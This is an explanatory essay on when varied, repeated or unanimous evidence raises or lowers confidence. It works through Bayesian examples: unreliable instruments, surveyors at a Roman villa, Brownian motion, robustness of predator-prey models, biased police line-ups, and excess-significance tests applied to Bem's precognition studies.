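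People can share sources of error in more ways than instruments can. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) describes a patient who gets the same diagnosis from two doctors. The doctors may have had similar training, read the same test results, or talked to each other. Each of these would make their diagnoses agree more often, but they call for different adjustments to confidence. If both doctors read the same faulty blood test, the second doctor's skill won't reveal the fault. Pilditch and colleagues report that in experiments people tend to overlook the redundancy when sources share evidence, but judge the effect of a shared background more accurately.

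### Is varied evidence always better?

It seems to follow that a scientist with one favourable result should seek the next from a different source. The general principle, which philosophers call the *variety-of-evidence thesis*, is that more diverse evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly, provided each piece of evidence would have the same strength alone. Many philosophers considered the thesis a truism until 2002, when Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* showed that it can fail.

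In their model, an instrument is either perfectly reliable or useless, and nobody knows which. Suppose an instrument has a 10 per cent chance of being reliable, and a useless one gives positive readings at random, one time in ten. A scientist uses it to test a hypothesis that starts at 50 per cent. One positive reading raises this to 68 per cent. If a second instrument of the same kind also gives a positive reading, the probability rises to 82 per cent. But if the scientist instead uses the first instrument again and gets another positive reading, it rises to 92 per cent.

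Repetition does better here because it also tests the instrument. A useless one would give two positive readings in a row only one time in a hundred, so after the second reading the instrument itself is about 85 per cent likely to be reliable, up from 36 per cent after the first. A reading from a new instrument does much less to show that the old one works. In this model, when two readings concern the same consequence of a hypothesis, the second is worth more from the old instrument whenever

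(1 − r)(1 − a) > 1/2,

where r is the chance that an instrument is reliable and a is the chance that a useless one gives a positive reading. In the example, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

The result depends on what it means for an instrument to be unreliable. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected that unreliable sources are often biased and not random. A bathroom scale that reads three kilos too heavy will do so again tomorrow. In his model, an unreliable source either always gives a positive report or always gives a negative one. Applied to the example above, with one useless instrument in ten stuck on positive and the rest stuck on negative, this changes only the value of repetition:

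| Probability of the hypothesis after | Useless instruments read at random | Useless instruments are stuck |
|---|---|---|
| one positive reading | 68% | 68% |
| a second from the same instrument | 92% | 68% |
| a second from another instrument | 82% | 82% |

A stuck instrument and a working one will both repeat their readings, so the scientist learns nothing from a second identical test. Claveau showed that in his model, two fully independent sources always confirm a hypothesis more strongly than one source used twice.

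The right model depends on the kind of error. Repeating a measurement protects well against a shaky hand or electrical noise. It would not have helped the biologists who studied mesosomes, because chemical fixation produced the same pockets in the bacterial membrane each time. A doubtful premise shared by several arguments is like a stuck instrument, because if it is false, it is false in all of them.

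### When passing a second test lowers confidence

Claveau and Grenier also modeled biased sources, and let them test different consequences of a hypothesis. They again found that varied evidence can support the hypothesis less than more uniform evidence does.

An archaeologist thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a Roman villa lies under a certain field. If there is a villa, there is a 50 per cent chance of finding roof tiles in the soil and a separate 50 per cent chance that its walls will show as marks in the crop. If there is no villa, the tiles and the marks each have a 10 per cent chance of appearing for other reasons. The archaeologist has to rely on a surveyor. Half of all surveyors are reliable and report exactly what is there, a quarter always report a find, and a quarter never do.

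The surveyor reports tiles. Let p = 0.5 and q = 0.1 be the chances of tiles with and without a villa, r = 0.5 the chance that the surveyor is reliable, and α = 0.5 the chance that an unreliable surveyor is of the kind who always reports a find. Then

P(report | villa) = rp + (1 − r)α = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50

P(report | no villa) = rq + (1 − r)α = 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30.

The likelihood ratio is 0.50 / 0.30, or about 1.67, which raises the probability of a villa from 50 to 62.5 per cent.

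Then the same surveyor reports marks in the crop. A reliable surveyor makes both reports only if both signs are present, which has a probability of p² with a villa and q² without one. A surveyor who always reports a find makes both reports regardless. So

P(both reports | villa) = rp² + (1 − r)α = 0.125 + 0.25 = 0.375

P(both reports | no villa) = rq² + (1 − r)α = 0.005 + 0.25 = 0.255.

The archaeologist should now be less confident that there is a villa, even though the surveyor has found a second, different sign of one. The likelihood ratio for the two reports together is about 1.47, lower than for the tiles alone, so the probability of a villa falls to about 59.5 per cent.

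It is easier to see what has happened by counting. Imagine 1,000 fields with a villa and 1,000 without:

| | Villa | No villa |
|---|---|---|
| A reliable surveyor reports tiles | 250 | 50 |
| A surveyor who always reports a find reports tiles | 250 | 250 |
| A reliable surveyor reports tiles and crop marks | 125 | 5 |
| A surveyor who always reports a find reports both | 250 | 250 |

When the surveyor also reports crop marks, half of the fields with a villa and a reliable surveyor drop out, because many real villas leave only one of the two signs. None of the fields with a biased surveyor drop out, because a biased surveyor always reports a find. The archaeologist's estimate of the chance that the surveyor is biased therefore rises from 25 per cent at the start to 62.5 per cent after the tiles and 79.4 per cent after the crop marks. A long run of unanimous reports can also raise the suspicion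 that their source is biased.

The second report helps rule out empty fields that had a reliable surveyor, leaving only 5 of those 50. But most of the empty fields that produced a report of tiles had a biased surveyor, and a second report from the same person cannot rule those out.

If a different surveyor, chosen independently, reports the crop marks, the two likelihood ratios multiply. They give (0.50 / 0.30)² ≈ 2.78, and the probability of a villa rises to about 73.5 per cent. The archaeologist should also trust the first surveyor slightly more than before, because the chance that he or she always reports a find falls from 62.5 to 58.8 per cent. All four ways of getting a second favourable report can be compared:

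| The second report comes from | Tiles again | Crop marks |
|---|---|---|
| the same surveyor | 62.5% | 59.5% |
| an independent surveyor | 73.5% | 73.5% |

With these numbers, a new surveyor helps the archaeologist by the same amount whichever sign the surveyor looks for. The benefit comes from the new surveyor's errors being independent of the old one's.

A second positive report from the same source can lower confidence even when the source is probably reliable. In an example from Claveau and Grenier, the source is 75 per cent likely to be reliable and, if unreliable, twice as likely to be biased against the hypothesis as in favour of it. Its first positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50 to 79 per cent, and a positive report on a different consequence then lowers it to 67 per cent. If the hypothesis is true, each consequence occurs only a third of the time, so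 two positive reports in a row are surprising even from a reliable source. Bovens and Hartmann, who had earlier found such falls with random instruments, noted that they are most widespread when the instrument is probably unreliable and likely to give positive readings anyway.

### How much of the thesis survives

Claveau and Grenier worked out how widespread these failures are by varying p, q, r and α over their whole range. Two positive reports about different consequences provide less confirmation than two about the same consequence in 28 per cent of the combinations when the reports come from a single source, and in 18 per cent when they come from two independent sources. These percentages would match how often scientists meet such a case only if all combinations were equally common.

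The failures all occur only when p + q is less than 1, meaning that the sign is more reliably absent when the hypothesis is false than present when it is true. Many good signs are like this. For example, Roman roof tiles are seldom found without a Roman building, but many Roman buildings leave no tiles. Claveau and Grenier cite a review that found the same pattern in most medical screening tests.

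By contrast, replacing one source with two whose reliabilities are fully independent increased confirmation for every combination of values. Someone who can add only one kind of variety is therefore safer looking for a source with different weaknesses than using the same source to answer a different question.

Real sources are seldom fully independent or fully dependent. Two laboratories may use different equipment but make the same doubtful assumption, and AI models trained on much of the same text may make the same mistakes. Claveau proposed a scale of independence from 0 to 1 and found that a small step towards independence can sometimes reduce confirmation, though in his model only when the sources were very unreliable. Claveau and Grenier later added different consequences and found that this could happen however reliable the sources were. They concluded that the thesis is a rule of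 thumb, right for about three combinations in four even in the worst case they studied.

The failures along this scale may come from the scale itself. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, found that the scale can produce negative probabilities. Suppose two sources each have a 2.5 per cent chance of being reliable and, if unreliable, a 90 per cent chance of being biased towards a positive report. If their degree of independence is 0.2, the scale gives a probability of −0.03 per cent that the first is reliable and the second is biased towards a positive report. Landes noted the same inconsistency in Claveau and Grenier's work.

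He proposed a simpler scale, on which two sources with a degree of independence of 0.3 are treated as independent with probability 0.3 and as a single source with probability 0.7. On this scale, more independence always means more confirmation in Claveau's model. Landes accepts that the defence is only partial, because it removes only the failures that intermediate degrees had introduced. The fall to 59.5 per cent in the villa example remains, because the surveyors there are either the same person or fully independent.

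The thesis can also fail when reliable sources make mistakes and biased ones respond partly to the truth, as Osimani and Landes showed in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023). In their model, one source can support a conclusion more strongly than two. But according to Landes's formula for this model, this happens only when a positive report from a biased source has a higher likelihood ratio than one from a reliable source, which stretches the usual meaning of "reliable". In *On the value of varied evidence for imprecise probabilities* (2025), Landes and Destercke found that the thesis also fails when people can give only a range for each probability.

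The archaeologist may have no second surveyor to ask. Bovens and Hartmann discuss calibration, which means trying an instrument on cases where the answer is already known. For example, one can test a dating method on objects that have their dates carved into them. A biased surveyor who always reports a find would pass a trial on a field full of tiles, so the archaeologist should send the surveyor who reported tiles to a field known to contain none. If the surveyor correctly reports nothing there, the surveyor must be reliable. The original report then has its full likelihood ratio of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, and the probability of a villa is 83 per cent, higher than a second, independent surveyor could have made it by agreeing.

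## Arguments that rule out rival explanations

The trial on an empty field was informative because a surveyor who always reports a find would have failed it. Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that robustness analysis works the same way. A new method adds support when it might not have given the same result if some rival explanation were true. A second method can therefore add support even if it is almost identical to the first, as long as the difference between them tests a rival explanation.

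### From pollen to the Sphinx

Schupbach's main example is Brownian motion, the jittering of suspended grains that later gave Perrin one of his counts of molecules. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown was looking through his microscope at pollen from a wildflower, *Clarkia pulchella*, in water, and saw particles moving about. He first satisfied himself that currents and evaporation were not the cause. Many other explanations remained, and he and later experimenters removed them by changing the experiment a little at a time:

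| What they saw moving | Rival explanation that this removed |
|---|---|
| Pollen of *Clarkia pulchella* in water | None yet |
| Pollen of other plants, in shapes from oblong to spherical | The unusual size and shape of *Clarkia* pollen |
| Other organic matter | A sexual drive in pollen |
| Powdered minerals, including a piece of the Sphinx | A vital force in organic matter |
| Particles in other fluids | Some peculiarity of water |
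| Particles in other containers and under other lighting | The apparatus or its surroundings |

Schupbach doesn't name the rival explanation that changing the fluid rules out, but the obvious one is a peculiarity of water. The size of the particles and the temperature of the fluid did affect the motion. In 1905 Albert Einstein explained the motion by the agitation of the fluid's molecules, and Perrin, reviewing the experiments, wrote that it "must be attributed to internal movements, characteristic of the fluid state".

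The experiment with powdered minerals used the same water, microscope and lighting as the experiments with pollen. It was still a better test of the vital force than twenty more kinds of pollen, because believers in a vital force would have expected all twenty to move. Nanninga's work on mesosomes also tested a rival explanation, but in that case the result disappeared and the rival explanation turned out to be right.

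These experiments were far from conditionally independent. If a vital force caused the motion, seeing one kind of pollen move would make it much more likely that the next kind would move too. Schupbach concludes that probabilistic independence is the wrong way to describe the variety scientists look for in such cases.

### What the eliminated rival was worth

Let H be the explanation that someone hopes to support, H′ a rival, E the earlier results and R the new one. Schupbach requires that H and H′ both explain E, that they compete with each other, and that the new method discriminates between them:

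P(R | H and E) ≈ 1 and P(R | H′ and E) ≈ 0.

He derives these two probabilities from a measure of how well a hypothesis explains a result. H must explain the new result almost perfectly, and H′ must explain its absence almost perfectly.

Suppose that a physicist has seen pollen and other organic matter move. She gives movements within the fluid (H) a probability of 20 per cent, a vital force (H′) 50 per cent and all other explanations together 30 per cent. Then she sees powdered stone move. This eliminates the vital force. If the other explanations fit the new result as well as H does, the probability of H rises to

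0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4.

Another physicist also gives H 20 per cent but never took the vital force seriously, and gave it only 5 per cent. For him, the same experiment raises H only to 0.2 / 0.95, or about 21 per cent. In general, the new probability of H is at least about

P(H | E) / (1 − P(H′ | E)),

and it is higher if the new result also counts against some of the other explanations. The gain therefore depends on how probable the eliminated rival was, which in turn depends on how plausible it was to begin with and how well it fitted the earlier results.

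The first physicist's probability for "other explanations" has also doubled, from 30 to 60 per cent. Eliminating one rival favours H over that rival, but not over explanations that nobody has tested or thought of. Brown had eliminated several wrong explanations by the time he finished testing minerals, but Einstein didn't supply the right one until almost 80 years later.

A vital force and movements within the fluid could both be real, so they do not exclude each other. Schupbach counts them as rivals because either would be enough to explain the motion, and the motion gives someone who accepts one no further reason to accept the other. Similarly, a wet lawn may mean that it rained, that the sprinkler was on, or both. Learning that the sprinkler is broken makes rain more probable, because the sprinkler can no longer explain the wet grass.

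### The intersection of independent lies

Schupbach thinks that his account also fits theoretical models, the subject of Levins's remark that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". The usual example is a model of predators and prey that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra devised in the 1920s. If V is the number of prey and P the number of predators, then

rate of change of V = rV − aVP

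rate of change of P = baVP − mP.

Here r is the rate at which prey multiply, m is the rate at which predators die, a measures how easily predators catch prey, and b measures how many new predators a given catch supports. Both populations are steady when V = m/(ab) and P = r/a.

A poison that kills both species at the same rate, k, lowers the growth rate of the prey to r − k and raises the death rate of the predators to m + k. The steady number of prey rises to (m + k)/(ab), and the steady number of predators falls to (r − k)/a. With r = 0.5, m = 0.3, a = 0.01 and b = 0.1, there are 300 prey and 50 predators without the poison. A poison with k = 0.1 changes these numbers to 400 and 40.

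The *Volterra principle* generalises this result. Other things being equal, anything that kills predators and prey indiscriminately will increase the prey population and reduce the predator population. Killing fewer of both has the opposite effect. Volterra wanted to explain why predatory fish had become more common in the Adriatic during the First World War, when people were fishing less.

The model contains several "lies", or false simplifications: its prey cannot hide, only predators limit their numbers, and its predators are never full. Its core assumptions, that more predators mean fewer prey and more prey mean more predators, are probably true of many real species. A biologist cannot tell from this model alone whether the Volterra principle comes from the core or from the lies. The principle still held in later models where prey could take cover, predators could get full, or predators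 had other food. According to Schupbach, each of these models rules out one rival explanation, that the principle is an artefact of the simplification the new model drops.

In 1993 Levins argued more cautiously that if the simplifications vary widely enough, one may conclude that the core usually leads to the result. *A crack in the track of the Hubble Constant* (2022) quotes his comment that this is "not very exciting as a mathematical theorem but may be good biology".

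### Agreement among models and facts about the world

Brown's powdered minerals could have stayed still, and he would then have learned something about nature. By contrast, mathematics alone settles whether a set of equations implies the Volterra principle. This difference underlies a long dispute about what agreement among models can show.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober criticised Levins in 1993. According to *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope* (2024), they held that we can rely on a prediction shared by several models only if we know that one of the models is true, since the prediction must then be true whichever model it is. But biologists know that all their models of predators and prey are false, and any number of false models can share a false consequence. Nancy Cartwright had also contrasted models with experiments in 1991. It would be a coincidence if separate experiments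 all produced the same wrong result, but she thought that we cannot argue this way from models.

In 2010, Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni defended the practice of checking whether a result survives changes to a model's assumptions, using economic models as their main case. They distinguished a model's core mechanism from two kinds of false assumption. Some leave out a real cause, such as a shortage of food for the prey in a predator-prey model. If the result changes when modellers put that cause back, they learn something about it. Others only make the mathematics manageable, such as the exact formula for how many prey each predator catches. A result that depends on one of these is an artefact. If the result survives many different formulas, they argued, modellers can be more confident that the core mechanism produces it. This assumes that the formulas would not all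 cause the same error. They proposed that, if the result is correct, whether one model gives it should be roughly independent of whether another does.

### The dispute since 2021

Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, disputes that assumption. If several bathroom scales from different makers all show 300 pounds, the best explanation is that the person on them weighs 300 pounds, because the weight causes each reading. But a real increase in prey does not cause a model's equations to imply an increase, so the truth of the conclusion does not explain why the models agree.

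The models are not conditionally independent either. Suppose a biologist knows that poison increased the number of prey in a lake but doesn't know why. When she learns that one model gives this result, she should expect the next model to give it too, because the two share a core. Conditional independence is more plausible if she already knows that the core causes the result in nature. Harris doubts even this version, because most models also share simplifications.

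In *Derivational Robustness and Independence* (2024), Lehtinen called the criticism of the independence condition cogent but replied that a small gain in confidence does not require independence. Only a high degree of confidence would require modellers to show that every false assumption is independent.

Harris (2025) argues in *Robustness Reexamined* that Schupbach's account cannot handle models with incompatible assumptions, although it seems to avoid the problem because it does not need independence either. One of her examples concerns climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Clouds are too small for climate simulations to represent directly, so each simulation uses a simplified formula for them. Suppose two simulations with incompatible cloud formulas both put climate sensitivity above 2°C. The philosopher Eric Winsberg had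 suggested that the second simulation rules out the rival explanation that the first cloud formula produced the result.

Harris replies that H must explain why the simulations agree, and the real climate sensitivity cannot do that alone. H has to say that the figure is above 2°C and that both simulations are suitable for finding this out, and not by luck. She then considers what a climate scientist might believe about the two formulas:

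- If the difference between them matters, at most one simulation can be suitable, so H has a probability of zero.
- If the difference does not matter, the simulations were bound to agree, so no rival predicts that they would disagree.
- If the scientist does not know whether it matters, one of these two problems must still arise.

The last step is doubtful, because someone who is unsure gives some probability to both possibilities. Suppose the scientist thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the choice of cloud formula makes no difference, and a 30 per cent chance that the simulations will agree even if it does. When they agree, the probability that the choice makes no difference rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.15), or about 77 per cent. The scientist has learned something about the simulations, but he still needs a reason to think that a result which does not depend on the cloud formula is more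 likely to be true of the climate.

Harris accepts that agreement among many models may still count as evidence, because at least one of them is probably suitable. She imagines a room in which exactly one person saw a murder and the others can only guess or lie. If one person after another names the same suspect without colluding, an investigator should become more confident, because the witness is more and more likely to be among those who have spoken. Requiring that one of the models be suitable is weaker than Orzack and Sober's requirement that one be true. Harris says the argument needs some justified idea of which models could be suitable and how well the existing ones cover the possibilities.

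Orzack and Sober returned to the dispute in a 2025 paper with Brian McLoone. According to Lehtinen (2026), in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, they object that accounts like Schupbach's treat logical truths as evidence. If a set of equations implies the Volterra principle, it does so necessarily. A perfect reasoner would therefore have given that implication a probability of 1 from the start, and being told of it could not change their mind.

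Lehtinen answers that real modellers do not know what a model implies until someone has worked it out. He proposes that when they derive a result from a new set of assumptions, they should become more confident that it depends on each assumption in the set. When they derive it without some assumption, they should become less confident that it depends on that one. Suppose that the first model consists of the core and three simplifications, and the second replaces one of the simplifications, that prey cannot hide. If the result still follows, the modellers can rule out that it depends on that simplification, and they should become more confident that it depends on the core.

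The second rule also prevents unnecessary assumptions from getting credit for a result. If a set of equations implies a result, it still does so after someone adds the assumption that the moon is made of green cheese. The first rule alone would give that assumption some credit, but the second rule gives it none because the result follows without it.

Lehtinen agrees with Schupbach that the gain in confidence depends on what the new result eliminates. Dropping an assumption that nobody suspected adds almost nothing, and deriving the same result twice from the same assumptions adds nothing. But he objects to the condition that P(R | H and E) be close to 1. A modeller who is almost sure that the next derivation will succeed must already think the changed assumption is irrelevant, and so has little to learn from it.

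This objection is mistaken about the condition, which concerns only what the modeller would expect if H were true. The first physicist was sure that powdered stone would move if H was true, but she gave it only a 50 per cent chance of moving because she was not sure of H. The argument also works without near-certainty. If the stone had an 80 per cent chance of moving under H and under the other explanations, and a 10 per cent chance under the vital force, seeing it move would still raise H from 20 to about 36 per cent. Lehtinen's point is stronger for models, since a real mechanism may not show up in the next simplified model.

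His rules concern what follows from what, and he accepts Orzack and Sober's point that they do not add to the direct evidence for a result. Applying them to the world requires data. Climate models reproduce past warming and project future warming. If varying the false assumptions shows that both results depend on the increase in carbon dioxide, then measurements that support the result about past warming indirectly support the projection. Simulations without the extra carbon dioxide typically fail to reproduce the observed warming of about 1°C. They test the core more strictly than any number of simulations that include the extra carbon dioxide.

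A model that produces an outcome without some factor does not show that the factor has no effect in reality. Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model produces racially segregated neighbourhoods from people's mild preference for neighbours of their own race. Lehtinen notes that racism in city planning may nonetheless have helped to segregate real cities, since either cause could have been enough on its own.

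Lehtinen and Harris now both accept that agreement among models does not by itself make a claim about the world highly probable. Lehtinen writes that the support it gives "may never be very strong". They disagree about whether it gives any support without further assumptions. Lehtinen thinks it gives a little whenever a suspected simplification turns out not to matter, even if other false assumptions remain. Harris wants a reason to believe that the models cover the possibilities that matter. McLoone, Orzack and Sober find no support within standard probability theory, though they invite other approaches. Lehtinen is surely right that people learn from derivations, or there would be no point in doing mathematics. But his best case for learning about the climate relies on measurements, which supports Harris's view that the step from models to the world needs its own justification.

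### The rival that the arguer had already decided

Harris describes a second room in which either everyone saw the murder or nobody did. Either way, they have all committed to giving the same answer, so once the first person has named a suspect, the investigator learns nothing by asking the others. Schupbach's condition requires the next answer to be very improbable if they are naming this suspect without having seen anything, but here it is certain.

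Suppose the owner of a bridge hires a consultant to argue that it can carry heavier lorries. In her first report, she calculates the stresses in the steel. In her second, she points out that similar bridges elsewhere carry such lorries safely, and in her third, that this one has stood for fifty years without a crack. These arguments can rule out rival explanations that concern the bridge. For example, the safety of similar bridges makes it less likely that she reached the conclusion of her first report only because of an arithmetic error.

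None of these arguments rules out the rival explanation that she would have concluded the bridge was strong enough anyway. If it were too weak, she would still have looked for a second and a third argument, and she would probably have found them. She was therefore about equally likely to find another argument whether or not the bridge is strong enough, so the likelihood ratio of her finding one is close to 1.

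The same consultant could produce better evidence by driving loaded lorries onto the bridge and measuring how far it bends, after agreeing to publish the result and deciding how much bending would count as failure. If the bridge is too weak, it will probably bend too far, whatever she hopes to report. Her loyalty to the owner could no longer explain a good result, though the result would not show that she had an open mind.

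## When unanimous support lowers confidence

In the villa example, where half of all surveyors were unreliable, a second favourable report from the same surveyor left the archaeologist less confident than the first had. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) showed that a failure affecting only one case in a hundred, or even one in ten thousand, can also make further agreement lower confidence once enough reports agree.

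### Ten witnesses and one suspect

Their main example is a police line-up, in which a witness tries to pick out the criminal from a suspect and five other people. In experiments with simulated crimes, witnesses picked the culprit 52 per cent of the time when he was in the line-up. When he was absent, 80 per cent of them still picked someone. If that 80 per cent chose at random among the six people, 13.3 per cent of all witnesses would pick the innocent suspect.

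Now suppose that one line-up in a hundred is biased. Perhaps the suspect is the only one with a beard, or an officer hints at the answer. In a biased line-up, 90 per cent of witnesses pick the suspect, whether or not the suspect is guilty. The people who later weigh the evidence do not know about the bias.

Let g = 0.52 and m = 0.133 be the chances that a witness at a fair line-up picks a guilty and an innocent suspect, b = 0.9 the chance at a biased one, and c = 0.01 the chance that the line-up is biased. The witnesses' choices are independent once we know whether the suspect is guilty and whether the line-up is fair. So, for n witnesses,

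P(all n pick him | guilty) = (1 − c)gⁿ + cbⁿ

P(all n pick him | innocent) = (1 − c)mⁿ + cbⁿ.

For three witnesses these are

0.99 × 0.52³ + 0.01 × 0.9³ = 0.1392 + 0.0073 = 0.1465

0.99 × 0.133³ + 0.01 × 0.9³ = 0.0023 + 0.0073 = 0.0096.

The likelihood ratio is about 15, which raises confidence in his guilt from even odds to 94 per cent. With ten witnesses, the probability that all of them accuse him is 0.00143 + 0.00349 = 0.00492 if he is guilty, and 0.00349 plus a negligible amount if he is innocent. The ratio falls to 1.4, and confidence to 59 per cent.

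| Witnesses, all picking the suspect | Probability of guilt if no line-ups are biased | Probability of guilt if 1% are biased | Probability that this line-up is biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.6% | 78.8% | 3% |
| 2 | 93.9% | 91.5% | 5% |
| 3 | 98.4% | 93.8% | 9% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 92.0% | 15% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 88.0% | 24% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 58.5% | 83% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 50.0% | 99.9% |

Confidence in the suspect's guilt begins to fall with the fourth identification. If he is innocent, three identifications in a row would be very unlikely at a fair line-up, so there is a 76 per cent chance that this one was biased and a 71 per cent chance that a fourth witness will pick him too. If he is guilty, the line-up was probably fair, and there is only a 54 per cent chance that a fourth witness will pick him. The fourth identification is therefore more probable if he is innocent, and has a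 likelihood ratio of about 0.75.

A witness who fails to pick the suspect can restore confidence in his guilt, because such a failure would be unusual at a biased line-up. The probability of guilt is 82 per cent if nine out of ten witnesses pick him and 97 per cent if eight do.

Unanimity is suspicious only where honest witnesses would often disagree. Derek Abbott, one of the researchers, gives a contrasting case in the University of Adelaide's *Overwhelming evidence?* (2016): if the suspect had held the witnesses hostage for a month, we would expect them all to recognise him. If such witnesses pick the right person 99 per cent of the time and the other numbers stay the same, ten unanimous identifications give a 99.6 per cent probability of guilt. In this model, a long unanimous run lowers confidence only if b is greater than g, meaning the failure produces agreement more reliably than the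 truth does.

When biased line-ups are rarer, it takes more agreeing witnesses before confidence starts to fall. If one line-up in ten thousand is biased, confidence peaks at 99.7 per cent with five unanimous witnesses, and with ten it is slightly lower than with three.

Gunn and colleagues admit that their model is crude. They treat a line-up as either perfectly fair or heavily biased, although real bias comes in degrees. They also assume that a bias affects every witness, when the police might run the procedure properly for some of them. They suspect that the true rate of failure is higher than 1 per cent.

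They also apply the model to an old rule of Jewish law. According to the Talmud, a court of 23 judges that unanimously found a defendant guilty of a capital crime had to acquit him. Borrowing figures from research on juries, they suppose that a judge votes to convict 75 per cent of guilty defendants and 14 per cent of innocent ones, or 95 per cent of both groups if the proceedings are biased. If 1 per cent of trials are biased and half of defendants are guilty, a unanimous vote to convict gives a 59 per cent probability of guilt. One dissenting vote raises this to 79 per cent, and three raise it to 99 per cent.

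These numbers are only illustrative. The researchers chose the 95 per cent figure arbitrarily, and they point out that judges who talk to one another do not vote independently. The Talmud passage they quote gives a different reason for the rule, which is that sentence must wait until the next day in case someone finds a new point for the defence. The statistical justification is modern, though it fits the rule well.

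### Lower than what?

"Lower" can mean three things here, and people who say that extra support "weakens" a case often leave open which they mean.

Confidence may rise less than expected. Three witnesses give 93.8 per cent, when someone who ignored the possibility of bias would have said 98.4. In some cases this is the worst that can happen. Encryption software needs large prime numbers, and often checks a candidate by running a randomised test many times. A prime always passes, and a number that is not prime passes each round with a probability of at most 1/4, so it should pass 64 rounds with a probability of at most 4⁻⁶⁴, or about 3 in 10³⁹. But Gunn and colleagues estimate that over a month there is a chance of about 2.6 in 10¹³ that a memory error will change the program so that it accepts everything. After 21 rounds, such an error is more likely than a non-prime passing by chance, and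 further rounds add almost no confidence. They never lower it, however, because a prime is at least as likely to pass as any other number, whether the computer is working or not.

Confidence may also end up lower than it would have been with fewer arguments, as it does when ten witnesses agree instead of three.

Finally, unanimous support may leave confidence lower than it was before anyone spoke, though not in the line-up model as it stands. The term for a biased line-up, cbⁿ, is the same whether the suspect is guilty or innocent, and the term for a fair one is always larger if he is guilty. The likelihood ratio therefore stays above 1 however many witnesses agree, and confidence falls towards 50 per cent without going below it.

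Unanimous support can push confidence below its starting point only if the failure is more likely when the conclusion is false. Suppose that 1 per cent of line-ups are biased when the suspect is guilty but 3 per cent when he is innocent, perhaps because officers with a weak case are more tempted to give hints. Two unanimous witnesses now give 87 per cent confidence in his guilt, five give 71, and eight give 43, which is below the 50 per cent we began with. Ten give 32 per cent. With more witnesses the figure approaches 25 per cent, because a suspect in a biased line-up is three times as likely to be innocent as guilty. If biased line-ups were instead more common when the suspect was guilty, confidence would stay above 50 per cent.

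The bridge owner's consultant may be an example. An owner who knows the bridge is sound can have it tested with loaded lorries, while one who fears it is weak has more reason to hire someone who will defend it whatever she finds. If so, a long series of arguments from the consultant, with no load test, could reasonably make a reader more worried about the bridge.

The La Jolla detective also ended below the starting point, although nothing had gone wrong with the evidence there.

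### Ten successful studies out of ten

Published research often looks unanimous. Researchers usually call a result *statistically significant* if a result at least as strong would occur less than 5 per cent of the time when there is no effect. The *power* of a study is its chance of getting a significant result when the effect is real. In Schimmack, in *Why most Multiple-Study Articles are False*, the central example is an article that reports ten studies, each with a power of 60 per cent. Even if the effect is real, about four of them should fail. The chance that all ten succeed is

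0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006, or 0.6 per cent.

If there is no effect, ten successes are far less likely still, at 0.05¹⁰. Taken at face value they favour a real effect by 12¹⁰, or about 62 billion, to 1. But suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the team would have found a way to report ten successes in any case. The likelihood ratio is then

(0.99 × 0.006 + 0.01) / 0.01 ≈ 1.6.

If the team had reported six successes and four failures, the ratio would have been about 94,000, assuming that a team that hides its failures never reports any. Ten reported successes are weaker evidence than six successes and four failures because they could easily have come from such a team.

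*Too True to be Bad* (Lakens and Etz, 2017) also argues that mixed results can support an effect. In a study with 80 per cent power, a significant result has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.05 = 16, and a non-significant one has a ratio of 0.2 / 0.95, or 1 to 4.75. Three results of each kind give a combined ratio of 16³ / 4.75³, or about 38 to 1 in favour of the effect, although many readers would call such a record inconclusive.

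This depends on the stated error rates being accurate. If researchers keep adjusting their analysis until the chance of a false positive is 50 per cent, a significant result has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.94, according to Lakens and Etz, who add that in extreme cases even long runs of successes tell us little. Ten such results, if independent, would still multiply to about 750, so a long run tells us little only when the researchers would have been almost as likely to succeed without an effect as with one.

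### Testing for too much success

Ioannidis and Trikalinos (2007), in *An exploratory test for an excess of significant findings*, turned this reasoning into a test. One first estimates the effect size, usually by pooling all the studies, then uses that estimate and each study's size to calculate its power. The sum of the powers is the expected number of significant results, so ten studies with 60 per cent power each should give about six. One then tests whether the actual number is too far above the expected number to be due to chance.

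Ioannidis and Trikalinos tried the test, which they call exploratory, on eight large *meta-analyses*, which combine the results of many studies of one question. Each covered more than 50 clinical trials. Six of the eight had a clear or possible excess of significant results, as did a group of ten meta-analyses of drugs for schizophrenia. An excess might mean that journals rejected studies without significant results, that researchers tried several analyses and reported the best, or that someone invented data. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

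Schimmack's version is an "incredibility index", the probability that a set of studies would have produced more failures than were reported. For ten successes in ten studies, each with 60 per cent power, the index is 99.4 per cent. He applied it to a famous 2011 article in which the psychologist Daryl Bem reported nine experiments, with over 1,000 participants, that seemed to show people sensing future events. In one experiment, participants guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture, before the computer had chosen where to put it. When the picture was erotic, they were right 53.1 per cent of the time.

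Nine of Bem's ten main tests were significant. If nobody can sense the future, the odds against this are about 54 billion to 1. But nine significant results are also surprising if people can sense the future, because the effects were small and the experiments should often have missed them. Schimmack's index for the article is 99.97 per cent. Francis, in *Too Good to Be True*, calculated that about 6.3 of the ten main tests should have been significant, and put the chance of nine or more at 5.8 per cent. Francis's result is much less striking, partly because Schimmack also counted Bem's tests of whether some kinds of people sense the future better than others. The result of such a calculation can depend heavily on which tests one includes.

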